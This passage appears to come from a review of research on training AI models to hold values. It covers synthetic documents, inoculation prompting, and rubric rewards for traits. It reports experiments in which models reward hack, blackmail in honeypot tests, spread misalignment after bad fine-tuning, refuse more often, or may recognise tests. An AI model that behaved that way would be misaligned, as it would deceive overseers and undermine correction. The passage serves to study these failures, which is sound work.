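4. The fourth learned from the documents and then from chats in which the model answered questions about its own values and beliefs.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They chose these tasks as the most likely to reduce misconduct, which gave the baseline a good chance to catch up. During the run, they tested the models on the honeypots, questions about the constitution and a lightweight version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment.

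The baseline improved, but the models trained on the documents kept their advantage. Kutasov and colleagues report that the documents and good chat data worked well with reinforcement learning and produced a better final model. They take the baseline's improvement as a sign that Claude's reinforcement learning had not caused the blackmail.

Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents. The other two versions also had better chat data, and no version had that chat data without the documents. The baseline might also have caught up in a longer run.

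In this experiment, good habits from the documents could earn reward during later training, so the result doesn't show whether the documents' effects would last if the reward did not depend on those habits or penalized them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the honeypots. But the company improved its reinforcement learning environments and rewards over the same period, so that record can't show how much the documents contributed.

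### Later training that rewards misconduct

Good pretraining documents offer little protection when later training teaches the opposite. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned its four main chat models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. All four models became misaligned in this way, and none of the pretraining mixes protected consistently against it. Yet the same models had kept their good habits through hundreds of millions of tokens of coding and multiple-choice training.

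Khursheed and colleagues found much the same with reinforcement learning. When a new reward favoured breaking the constitution their models had learned, the models broke it. They were slower than the original model to start answering harmful requests, but by the end of training they did so nearly as often. Some effects lasted. For example, on written tasks unlike those in the new training, the models still exploited scoring flaws less often than the original model.

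The delay may come from what *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls a safety buffer. If a model rarely gives bad replies, reinforcement learning has few of them to strengthen. In one of the paper's environments, two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned a harmful exploit, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none of it. The buffer lasts only while bad replies stay rare, because once a few appear and earn reward, they become more common.

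In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, however, a model whose constitution had no rule against harm was about as slow to learn, so the delay did not come specifically from learning that rule. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a finding by Baines and colleagues that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data can erase the effects of midtraining.

A developer could instead accept that some later training will reward bad behaviour and try to stop it from spreading. One method, inoculation prompting, involves telling the model during training that bad behaviour is wanted in this case, so that it is less likely to behave that way elsewhere. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve the same effect with documents.

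Researchers added a new, initially meaningless token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which the new token stood for a quarantine mode, where AIs may misbehave for research purposes although they behave well elsewhere. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

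The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had never read the documents. On six broader tests, the average rates of misconduct were 17% and 41%, respectively. So the meaning of the token survived the ordinary chat training and limited what the model learned from the dangerous advice.

O'Brien and colleagues also used GRPO to reward dangerous advice directly. Without protection, the model misbehaved in almost every test by the end of training. The most varied set of documents, which covered risky advice, AIs acting on their own and malicious users, kept misconduct outside quarantine mode near zero in every run. With each narrower set, and with inoculation prompting, misconduct spread in at least one run.

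This protection was fragile. An ordinary system prompt that put the model in "quarantine mode" without the special token raised the rate of risky advice in the supervised experiment from 21% to 51%. When GRPO also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, adding such instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misconduct. Inoculation prompting worked better in that experiment and reduced risky advice more in the supervised one. The method did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results on one with 550 billion, though the researchers had tuned it only for the middle size.

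The documents defending reward hacking in *Shallow Beliefs* were written with a similar aim. The model came to endorse their view, even in debates. After reinforcement learning had taught it to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents. So the documents made misalignment worse, while inoculation prompting prevented it in models without the documents.

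But when documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that later learned to hack also took up those stances. *Shallow Beliefs* concludes that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. This could explain why O'Brien and colleagues' token worked, since it had no earlier meaning. However, their system prompts also named the token throughout the harmful training, while the models in *Shallow Beliefs* got no reminder of their documents, and this difference could also explain the contrast.

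### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main designs. The fourth column shows how the later training related to the values or limits the researchers tried to teach.

| Experiment | Value data | Later training | Relation to the values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens about AIs facing dilemmas | SFT and DPO | Some safety data, mostly on other risks | Most of the gap lasted |
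| OpenAI | 340 million tokens from the same collection | SFT and RLVR | Ignored them | Gap remained only close to the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents, with or without good chats | SFT and reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Favoured them | Advantage lasted |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million tokens about a quarantine mode | SFT or GRPO on dangerous advice | Opposed good conduct | Misconduct spread less in some set-ups |
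| Khursheed and colleagues | Constitution documents, chats and rewards | Reinforcement learning for rule-breaking | Opposed them | Models broke the rules, but some traits lasted |

The direction of later training seems to explain much of whether the effects last. They lasted when the reward favoured the values and were largely lost when it opposed them. *Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence within a single study, as good habits survived training on Python exercises but not on harmful advice. Both tests used supervised training, though. None of these experiments trained the same starting models using reinforcement learning with rewards that favour, ignore and oppose the values, so for reinforcement learning this explanation rests on comparisons between different models and laboratories.

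OpenAI tested how much the similarity between the documents and the evaluation matters by giving the same models all three kinds of test. The effect was clearest on questions like those behind the documents and mostly disappeared on realistic tasks. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's honeypots were also quite unlike its constitution documents. *Alignment Pretraining* used only multiple-choice questions, so its lasting effect might also have disappeared on realistic tests.

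The kind of document used could explain why the two companies' results differ. OpenAI's documents describe AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, with some explanation of the choice, while Anthropic's discuss a whole character and the reasons behind it. Anthropic found that some styles of document worked much better than others, but it did not follow each style through reinforcement learning in those comparisons, so this explanation remains a guess. O'Brien and colleagues did compare documents on different subjects under reinforcement learning. Documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge did not stop misconduct from spreading, so content mattered in that experiment.

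The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but that is close to the largest amount in Anthropic's document experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports a lasting effect from 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining, although in a smaller model. In supervised experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, 10 million tokens had little effect and 300 million worked best. With 1.8 billion, the rate of risky advice rose again, from 26% to 38%. They suspect that so many examples of misconduct began to outweigh the message that it belonged only in quarantine mode. That problem should not arise with documents that show only good behaviour.

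Other explanations are harder to judge. Anthropic's models had a little safety data in supervised training and plenty in reinforcement learning, which may have helped them apply what they had read to their own behaviour. OpenAI's models had no such data. They also reasoned before answering, unlike the models in *Alignment Pretraining*. OpenAI leaves open how far such documents merely help models recognise when they are being tested.

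To separate these explanations, a laboratory could train one copy of a model on Anthropic's documents, one on the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and one on neutral text of the same length. Three copies of each trained model would then go through reinforcement learning, one rewarded for harmlessness, one for correct mathematics and one for misconduct. Testing all nine models on multiple-choice questions and agentic tasks would show whether differences between them came from the documents or the reward.

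The runs that reward only mathematics would be the most informative for the case of the woman asking about her father. In her case, the reward model scores two-sided and steering replies equally, so its reward, like a reward for mathematics alone, doesn't depend on the value at stake. The existing evidence is weakest for this kind of reward. When OpenAI used one, the documents made little consistent difference to how the models behaved in conversation.

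## Training signals that fit two motives equally well

When OpenAI trained models on mathematics, the reward was unrelated to the values in the documents. In other cases, training rewards the right behaviour, but two different motives could produce it. For example, a model might behave well because it respects the user's decision or because it wants the user's approval. Baines and colleagues deliberately built a task with this ambiguity. They controlled how many training examples distinguished the two motives, then tested whether synthetic documents could determine which one a model learned.

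### The dispatch task

In an invented trading world, an AI clerk reads a docket of runs and assigns each run to a crew. The clerk could be choosing the crew with the lowest total quote, or it could be following a charter that never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill rating at least matches the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs this week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with more deferrals this quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank.

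One training docket is a text message from someone on the night shift who needs an answer before the 3am tide. The run has a difficulty of 4 and needs three sailors for five days and a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty, have done fewer than three runs this week, and are equal on every tie-break except registry rank.

| Crew | Skill | Registry rank | Total quote (coins) |
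|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 8 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 27 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 7 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 19 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 34 | 890 |

Under the charter, the run goes to Kest because only Kest has the skill for it. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, which includes 40 to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for the specialty. The answer in the training data is a single line that assigns the run to Kest without giving a reason.

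If Kest charged 240 coins to mobilise instead of 40, Kest's total would be 605, and Uvara would be the cheapest at 510. A clerk who follows the charter would still pick Kest, but one who minimises cost would pick Uvara. Baines and colleagues created conflicts in the same way, by changing the quotes, which are irrelevant under the charter.

They also had language models write two sets of documents, each about 47.5 million tokens. One set described AI clerks whose purpose is to apply the charter exactly, and the other described clerks whose purpose is to keep costs down. To make the sets comparable, a planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary based on a 52-word background note that mentioned neither rule. Another model then wrote the document twice, once for each rule. The researchers designed each set to promote its own rule without arguing against the other.

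The researchers trained each pretrained model on its documents four times, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and trained a control model on ordinary text alone. They then gave all the models the same general instruction training, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 dockets, and tested them on conflicting dockets in layouts absent from training.

### Which motive the models learned

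The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of conflicts in which the model picked the charter's crew, then the share in which it picked the cheapest crew. In the remaining conflicts, it named another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Documents | All 8,192 dockets fit both motives | 164 dockets favour the charter | 164 dockets favour the cheapest crew |
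|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 92% / 5% | 13% / 82% |
| None | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 5% / 92% |
| Cost | 5% / 92% | 38% / 46% | 0% / 62% |

When every docket fitted both motives, the documents largely determined which motive the models followed. Models trained on identical dockets followed the motive from their documents 90% of the time when it was the charter and 92% of the time when it was cost.

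Training on dockets that fit both motives changed the odds between them, although the result for ties between replies might suggest that it would not. Before this training, the model with the charter documents picked the charter's crew in 33% of conflicts and the cheapest in 14%, odds of about 2.4:1. The control model's odds were almost the same, at 16% to 7%, though more than half of its answers were unreadable. After both models trained on the same dockets, the odds were about 13:1 for the charter model and 0.7:1 for the control.

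This doesn't contradict the theory, because the tie result doesn't cover motives that diverge only on new prompts, and the training here was supervised. But it means a developer can't assume that ambiguous training will preserve the choices measured at the start. This may be because the models couldn't do the task well before training on the dockets. If so, the dockets taught them to do it, and the documents influenced which of two calculations they learned.

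An earlier experiment had a similar result. Anthropic trained one model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on documents that explained it by pro-American values. Both models then learned the same cheese preferences from the same examples. Each generalised to the value in its own documents.

Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment with six models and added a stricter test. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, the researchers computed

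T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is the strength of the value after each kind of training. Suppose the score is 0.4 with neither, 0.4 with cheese only and 0.6 with documents only. A model with both must then score above 0.6 before the combination gets any credit.

Six models and two values gave twelve such comparisons. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect, 0.20, was for affordability in a Mistral model that showed almost no effect for American values. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese examples than with them. So documents can influence how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but in this experiment they did so unreliably. The dispatch task provides better evidence, because the charter and control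 models began with nearly equal odds and moved far apart only after the dockets.

### The effect of 164 contrary examples

In another version of the training data, 164 of the 8,192 dockets were conflicts in which the correct answer was the cheapest crew. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. When the correct answer in 164 conflicts followed the charter instead, the cost model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

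Only 2% of the dockets distinguish the two motives, and all of them count against the charter motive. The other 8,028 contain no evidence either way. Suppose a clerk with either motive follows it in 95% of conflicts and picks the other rule's crew in the remaining 5%. By Bayes' rule, each contrary docket then multiplies the odds against the charter motive by 19. Even if the documents had made that motive a million times as likely as the other at the start, five contrary dockets would be enough to make it the less likely of the two.

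The supervised loss works in a similar way. If a model gives the cheapest crew a probability of 7%, a docket with that crew as the right answer adds −log 0.07, or about 2.7, to the loss. A docket that fits both motives adds only about 0.02 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 98%. Under these assumptions, the 2% of dockets that are contrary would account for almost three quarters of the loss, and the main way left to reduce the loss is to learn a different motive.

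So the result shows that ambiguous examples don't protect the intended value. It doesn't show that a small minority of examples can override the documents when the majority supports that value. A developer might have thousands of conversations in which two-sided advice also pleases the user. If the only conversations that separate giving two-sided advice from pleasing the user are 164 in which the assistant congratulates someone on a bad decision, the model will probably learn to please.

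A few well-chosen examples can also help. Without any documents, 164 dockets that favoured the charter raised the control model's rate from 37% to 77%. A developer who can identify situations where a good and a bad motive lead to different behaviour may therefore get much of the benefit by writing a few demonstrations. Documents are more useful when the developer cannot foresee those situations.

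*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes the documents' effects as erased in its abstract, which is nearly true of the charter documents. With only ambiguous dockets, these documents multiplied the odds that the model chose the charter's crew over the cheapest one by about 19 compared with the control. With 164 contrary dockets, the multiple was still about three, but the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

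The cost documents lost less of their influence. They multiplied the odds of the model choosing the cheapest crew by about 12 with ambiguous dockets and by about 10 with contrary ones. The rate of choosing that crew fell from 92% to 46% mainly because the contrary dockets made that choice less likely in the control model too. These multiples are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but almost all of the documents' influence seems to have remained.

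This was the exception among the models Baines and colleagues tested. When the dockets were ambiguous, the charter documents raised Gemma 3 27B's rate of following the charter from 43% to 75%. With 164 contrary dockets, the rate was 5% with the documents and 10% without them. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern, and Gemma 3 4B never responded to the documents.

Adding more documents made little difference. The 47.5 million tokens of charter documents were repeated four times, for 190 million tokens of training. When a larger set raised that total to a billion, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 89% of the time after training on ambiguous dockets and 17% after training on contrary ones. Mixing in conflicts, with 10% of the dockets favouring each side, also removed most of the documents' benefit.

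### When most examples do favour the value

Baines and colleagues ran a related test on honeypots, in which most of the fine-tuning data actively supported the intended values. They took Anthropic's published set of nearly 10,000 good responses with reasoning, had Claude write a bad response to each prompt, and replaced some of the good responses with the bad ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved. The original chat model misbehaved 67% of the time.

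| Share of bad responses | With documents about the values | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents kept most of their advantage, 34 percentage points compared with 38. But misbehaviour rose fivefold when 2% of the responses were bad, so even a majority of good examples gave limited protection. With 20% bad responses, the model with the documents misbehaved at the original rate of 67%. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the responses were bad.

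This makes the dispatch result seem less peculiar to ambiguous dockets. It also contrasts with Anthropic's original report, in which misbehaviour rose more gradually as bad responses replaced good ones. Baines and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's curve started at about 50% with no bad responses, although the rate was 5% or less in another result from the same work and in the released model itself. Starting that high left the curve little room to rise. But Baines and colleagues had to recreate the bad responses and part of the training mix, so the two experiments were not identical.

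### What the models said about the charter

The contrary dockets changed GLM-4.5-Air's behavior but had little effect on its answers to questions about the charter and crew selection. Baines and colleagues compared two versions with the charter documents, one trained only on ambiguous dockets and the other with the 164 contrary ones. The two versions did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the charter and listed its criteria about equally often when asked how they would choose a crew.

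The two models also answered similarly when asked general questions in which a rule conflicted with profit. In one question, a company's fairness policy says the next order should go to a supplier it has cancelled on twice, but another supplier is cheaper this time. A developer who relied on these conversations would have judged the two models almost equally faithful to the charter, although one followed it in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. *Shallow Beliefs* found a similar gap between a model's stated view of reward hacking and the effects of later training.

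The researchers tried prompting Gemma 3 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter, which they mentioned only by name. Neither prompt significantly increased its use of the charter. Only a prompt that set out the charter's rules, which the documents were meant to have taught, did so. The model may not have connected the charter's name with its procedure, or it may have made the connection but given the procedure little weight in its choice.

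The researchers also made the motive more explicit in the training answers. Some answers now included a phrase such as "Registry precedence preserved" and said that the clerk had acted under the charter. This had no strong effect on Gemma 3 12B. Such a phrase names the rule without explaining how it led to the answer, so it is a much weaker intervention than the ethical reasoning in the conversations Anthropic used to train Claude.

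### Rules that no demonstration used

A constitution covers more situations than a developer can demonstrate. To imitate this, Baines and colleagues excluded two of the charter's seven crew-selection clauses from the demonstrations. The limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals appeared in the documents, but neither determined the choice of crew in any training docket.

When one of these two clauses decided the test docket, the charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% on one model and from 26% to 37% on another. Both models were still wrong about half the time or more. By comparison, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of conflicts after ambiguous dockets when it had practised the clauses that mattered.

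The kind of document also mattered. About half of the documents in each set worked through a case. One is a memo correcting a terminal operator who assigned a run to a crew called Foxstar because of its low registry number. Four crews were tied on runs completed and days waited, so the operator should have compared deferrals and given the run to Pearltide. The other half described the practice and its purpose. They could include a brief illustration, but they didn't take a set of crews through to a decision.

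On Gemma 3 12B, the full set of documents raised the rate of following the charter from 22% to 65% after ambiguous dockets. A set of the same size with no worked cases raised it only to 37%. For the cost documents, removing the worked cases made almost no difference, perhaps because picking the lowest total needs less explanation or because the model already tended to do so.

This is compatible with Anthropic's success with documents that discussed its constitution freely. A charter with ordered tie-breaks is a procedure, so a model has to learn how to carry it out as well as why it matters. Leaving a decision to the user takes less calculation but still requires judgement about what to mention. A few worked conversations in the documents might help teach that judgement.

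### Python 4

Baines and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in a second experiment, about an invented programming language called Python 4. Its rules include ending every line with two semicolons and stating how much memory each variable needs. The documents covered eight coding rules that the researchers later tested. The coding examples that followed used only four of them. The unused rules included writing the word AND in capitals and multiplying nested lists with the @ sign.

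The table shows how often models used each group of rules on questions designed to call for them, before and after training on 1,024 examples. About a tenth of the examples were ordinary chat.

| Model | Demonstrated rules, before | Demonstrated rules, after | Other rules, before | Other rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 88% | 60% | 24% |
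| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% | 75% | 50% |

The researchers were surprised that the examples strengthened the rules they used and weakened the rest, even though no example broke any of the other rules. Those rules may have weakened because the examples also fit two explanations. The person writing them could be using full Python 4, or ordinary Python with four changes. A model that learned the second explanation would give up the other rules.

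The larger models seem to have kept more, but they also trained on more text about Python 4. The smallest trained on 22 million tokens and GLM-4.5-Air on 200 million. When all three trained on 40 million tokens, GLM-4.5-Air's rate for the other rules fell to 11%, below the 31-billion-parameter Gemma's 26%. More documents therefore helped GLM-4.5-Air keep rules it never practised, though they did little to protect it from contrary examples in the dispatch task.

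If values behave like coding rules, a developer who demonstrates only part of a constitution could weaken the parts left out. That risk is worth testing for, even though values may be more closely connected than the arbitrary rules of an invented language, and Anthropic's advice data improved Claude's behaviour in situations the data didn't cover.

Baines and colleagues also warn against judging this kind of learning by task success. The models solved more and more problems whose reference solutions used a rule that had not been demonstrated, but they nearly always used a workaround, such as multiplying lists with nested loops instead of the @ operator.

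### Reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations

The experiments so far taught the task by imitation. To test reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on documents, then added the resulting change in weights to the released chat model. After supervised training on ambiguous dockets, the model followed the charter in 40% of conflicts if it had been trained on the charter documents and 20% if it had not. Both versions still picked the cheapest crew more often than they followed the charter.

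The researchers instead used a variant of GRPO to train the model on the same kind of docket. Because the charter and the lowest quote always gave the same answer, the model could earn the reward by acting on either motive. The charter documents made a difference of 8 percentage points in the run where the model answered directly, and 34 in the run where it reasoned visibly first.

Reasoning may help because the model can recall the charter and work through its clauses before naming a crew. A model that must answer immediately may rely on whatever shortcut it already has, and the released Gemma tended to pick the cheapest crew before any docket training. But the run without reasoning also lasted 768 updates, while the run with reasoning lasted 256. The longer training could have weakened the documents' effect regardless of reasoning. Comparing the two runs after the same number of updates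 would help separate these explanations.

The tie result doesn't directly predict what happens here either, because the motives diverge only on the test dockets. A KL penalty could still have limited the change indirectly by keeping the weights closer to their starting values, but the researchers used none in their reinforcement learning on Python 4.

The Python 4 run started from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma that the researchers had first trained on 512 coding examples, and it lasted 64 updates. The model could run its code in a Python 4 interpreter. A program earned 1 point if it passed every test without a warning and nothing otherwise. The model lost 0.1 points for submitting no program and 0.25 for running out of space.

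Use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%. Use of the other rules, which had fallen in the supervised experiments, also rose but levelled off at around 20%. This second rise is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the reward itself may have caused part of it for two of the four rules. The interpreter issues a warning when a program writes "and" in lower case or a large number without underscores, and a program that triggered a warning lost its point.

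### How much depends on the setting

Using an invented charter lets researchers know exactly what the model has read about it, but the charter lacks the background that pretraining gives a real value. Pretraining text contains many examples of people respecting one another's decisions, but none of a crew winning a run on quarterly deferrals. A model might need fewer documents to learn a familiar value, and contrary examples might weaken it less. But bad motives are familiar too, and the desire to please probably appears in pretraining text about as often as respect for another person's choice.

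Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences between them could be due to chance. The falls from 90% to 13% and from 75% to 5% are probably too large to be due to chance, and the pattern held on three models from two families. The reinforcement learning comparison is weaker evidence because it used one model, with documents added by combining weights, and that model had responded only weakly to the documents even under supervised training.

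The dockets also had an advantage because they came last in training and had the same form as the test, and no later stage corrected what the model had learned from the contrary ones. In a developer's pipeline, a few bad examples might come early and be followed by thousands of good ones. But the developer may never notice the bad examples, particularly if a reward model or an earlier language model produced them.

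Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect the large developers to have better ones. Anthropic, for example, combines its constitution documents with carefully written chats and varied reinforcement learning. The chats and reinforcement learning can provide examples and rewards that favour the intended motive when it conflicts with another, which the ambiguous dockets lacked. The documents then don't have to determine alone which motive the model learns, but someone has to recognise the conflict before they can write the example or design the reward.

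## Putting the values into the reward instead, and how the two routes mix

A developer who recognises that two motives can lead to different replies can also design the reward to distinguish between those replies. For questions like the one from the woman whose father has dementia, a language model could grade each reply against a short list of criteria, called a rubric. A reply might gain points for making a fair case for both options and lose points for leaving out facts that favour one side.

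Xing's inattentive labeller picked the better reply only 52.5% of the time. If a rubric raised attention from 0.05 to 1, a grader would pick the better reply 88% of the time, and the developer would need about 1/400 as many judgements. The data-processing inequality still applies, but people's values reach the reward through the rubric as well as through comparisons.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

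In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) and awareness of power imbalances (which includes protecting the weaker party's agency). A language model wrote realistic conversations, each from a description of one trait and one of 12 subject areas. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

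In one of them, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply has to retract the claim clearly, invent no new citations, and separate the evidence on Crohn's from the evidence on ulcerative colitis.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, all of it on the standard mix. On held-out conversations testing seven of the traits, the score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607. The researchers did no synthetic-document training beforehand, so that can't explain the gains. The table shows how the main model and three variants did on tests that others had built for other purposes.

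| Subjects of the added conversations | Reward on them | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | Trait criteria | Better on 44 of 53 tests, average gain 9.1 points |
| Health only | Trait criteria | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, average gain 11.3 points |
| All except health and science | Trait criteria | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| All 12 | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

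The last row matters most for the information-loss claim. That model was trained on the same conversations, but its reward measured only helpfulness and instruction-following. The model trained with the trait criteria made significant gains on 7 of the same 10 tests. The helpfulness reward apparently missed differences between replies that the trait criteria captured, and training on difficult conversations did not make up for that.

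The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chats. To check whether this explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits. Across the other 13, the average gain is about 0.06, and it is close to zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning. More frequent refusals may therefore explain much of the improvement on those two.

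The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests use prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or user reports, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain might be smaller because ordinary prompts leave less room for improvement, or because part of the effect depends on prompts that look like tests.

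The trait-trained model also scored seven points higher than the baseline on a software engineering benchmark, which is surprising because the added data consisted of conversations. Differences between training runs could produce a gap that large, and the paper's error bars cover only variation between test samples. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the health-only model also improved and the model with the helpfulness reward did not.

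The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the health-only model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But in separate monitoring tests that included such tasks, the model trained on all 12 subjects misbehaved about as often as the baseline (49.7% versus 47.3%).

### Persistence after trait training

The researchers then began the test conversations with prompts telling the models to play harmful roles. On five health and mental-health tests, playing a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful medical role raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so trait training had not simply taught the model to ignore role prompts.

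They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Test | Fall in the model with no reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

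Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trait-trained model much less of the damage spread to other subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, none of the pretraining mixes consistently protected against this kind of spread.

The comparison model in this test had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench good behaviour just as well. Fine-tuning the baseline from their other experiments on the same bad advice would have settled this.

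### The same reward on more varied prompts

A reward can also fail because training never applies it to the right kind of prompt. Claude 4's safety training, for example, lacked agentic scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues tested a simple change, starting from a supervised version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.

In the original tasks, a user makes a harmful request or tries to persuade the model to abandon its rules, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's message but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were not useful for the request, and the model never had to act on its own.

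The model improved faster on the honeypots when the training mix included these versions. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misconduct substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its results section. The second description is safer. The researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, so it's unclear which helped. The model may have come to treat a list of tools as a sign that it didn't need to behave as it does in chat.

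The gain came from practising good conduct in a wider range of settings. The user's requests stayed the same, and no new information about values was needed. A developer whose model steers users should therefore check whether the reward model fails to detect steering, or whether the training prompts just include too few people asking for advice.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents, good conversations and varied reinforcement learning add to one another. They say that documents and conversations do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim to prevent reward hacking. Developers would still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

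### How the supervised model and the reward model shape each other

The reward and the other training data are two routes into the policy, but in practice each helps to produce the other. InstructGPT is an early example.

The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that starts as a copy of the supervised model. According to an appendix, however, Ouyang and colleagues started the final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. They got similar results when they started from the supervised model or from plain GPT-3. The similarity was in overall performance, so the three reward models could still have differed on particular values.

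The supervised models also wrote most of the replies that labellers compared, so demonstrations influence the reward model however it is initialised. If the supervised model almost always steers people who ask for advice, labellers will rarely see a two-sided reply next to a steering one, and the reward model will get little data on which kind labellers prefer.

The reward model also influenced the supervised stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They therefore chose the final supervised models by reward model score. They chose the prompt for their GPT-3 baseline the same way. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that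 scored highest.

The researchers trained separate supervised models to start reinforcement learning from, so this selection did not directly set the starting point. They trained those models for two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and chose among them by their losses on demonstrations and pretraining text. Choosing a checkpoint also transmits a preference only weakly, because a choice among 16 candidates conveys at most four bits, whereas reinforcement learning applies the score to hundreds of thousands of replies.

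The two routes are more closely linked when they use the same constitution. Anthropic uses its 2026 constitution to write training conversations and to rank responses, and it used the shorter list of principles in Constitutional AI for both purposes.

If the same model uses the same constitution to write the demonstrations and to judge the replies, the demonstrations add little to the information bound, because they mostly repeat what the reward already reflects. Anything the constitution leaves out will probably be missing from both the demonstrations and the reward.

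The overlap also has an advantage, because a reward that favours the same conduct as the demonstrations helps that conduct persist, as in Anthropic's experiment that trained on documents and then used reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Drawing the demonstrations and the reward from the same source therefore makes the intended values more durable, but does little to correct mistakes in them.

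### Values that reward models inherit

Even without a shared constitution, a reward model inherits values from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

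The researchers sorted the words using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled. Words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. But even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

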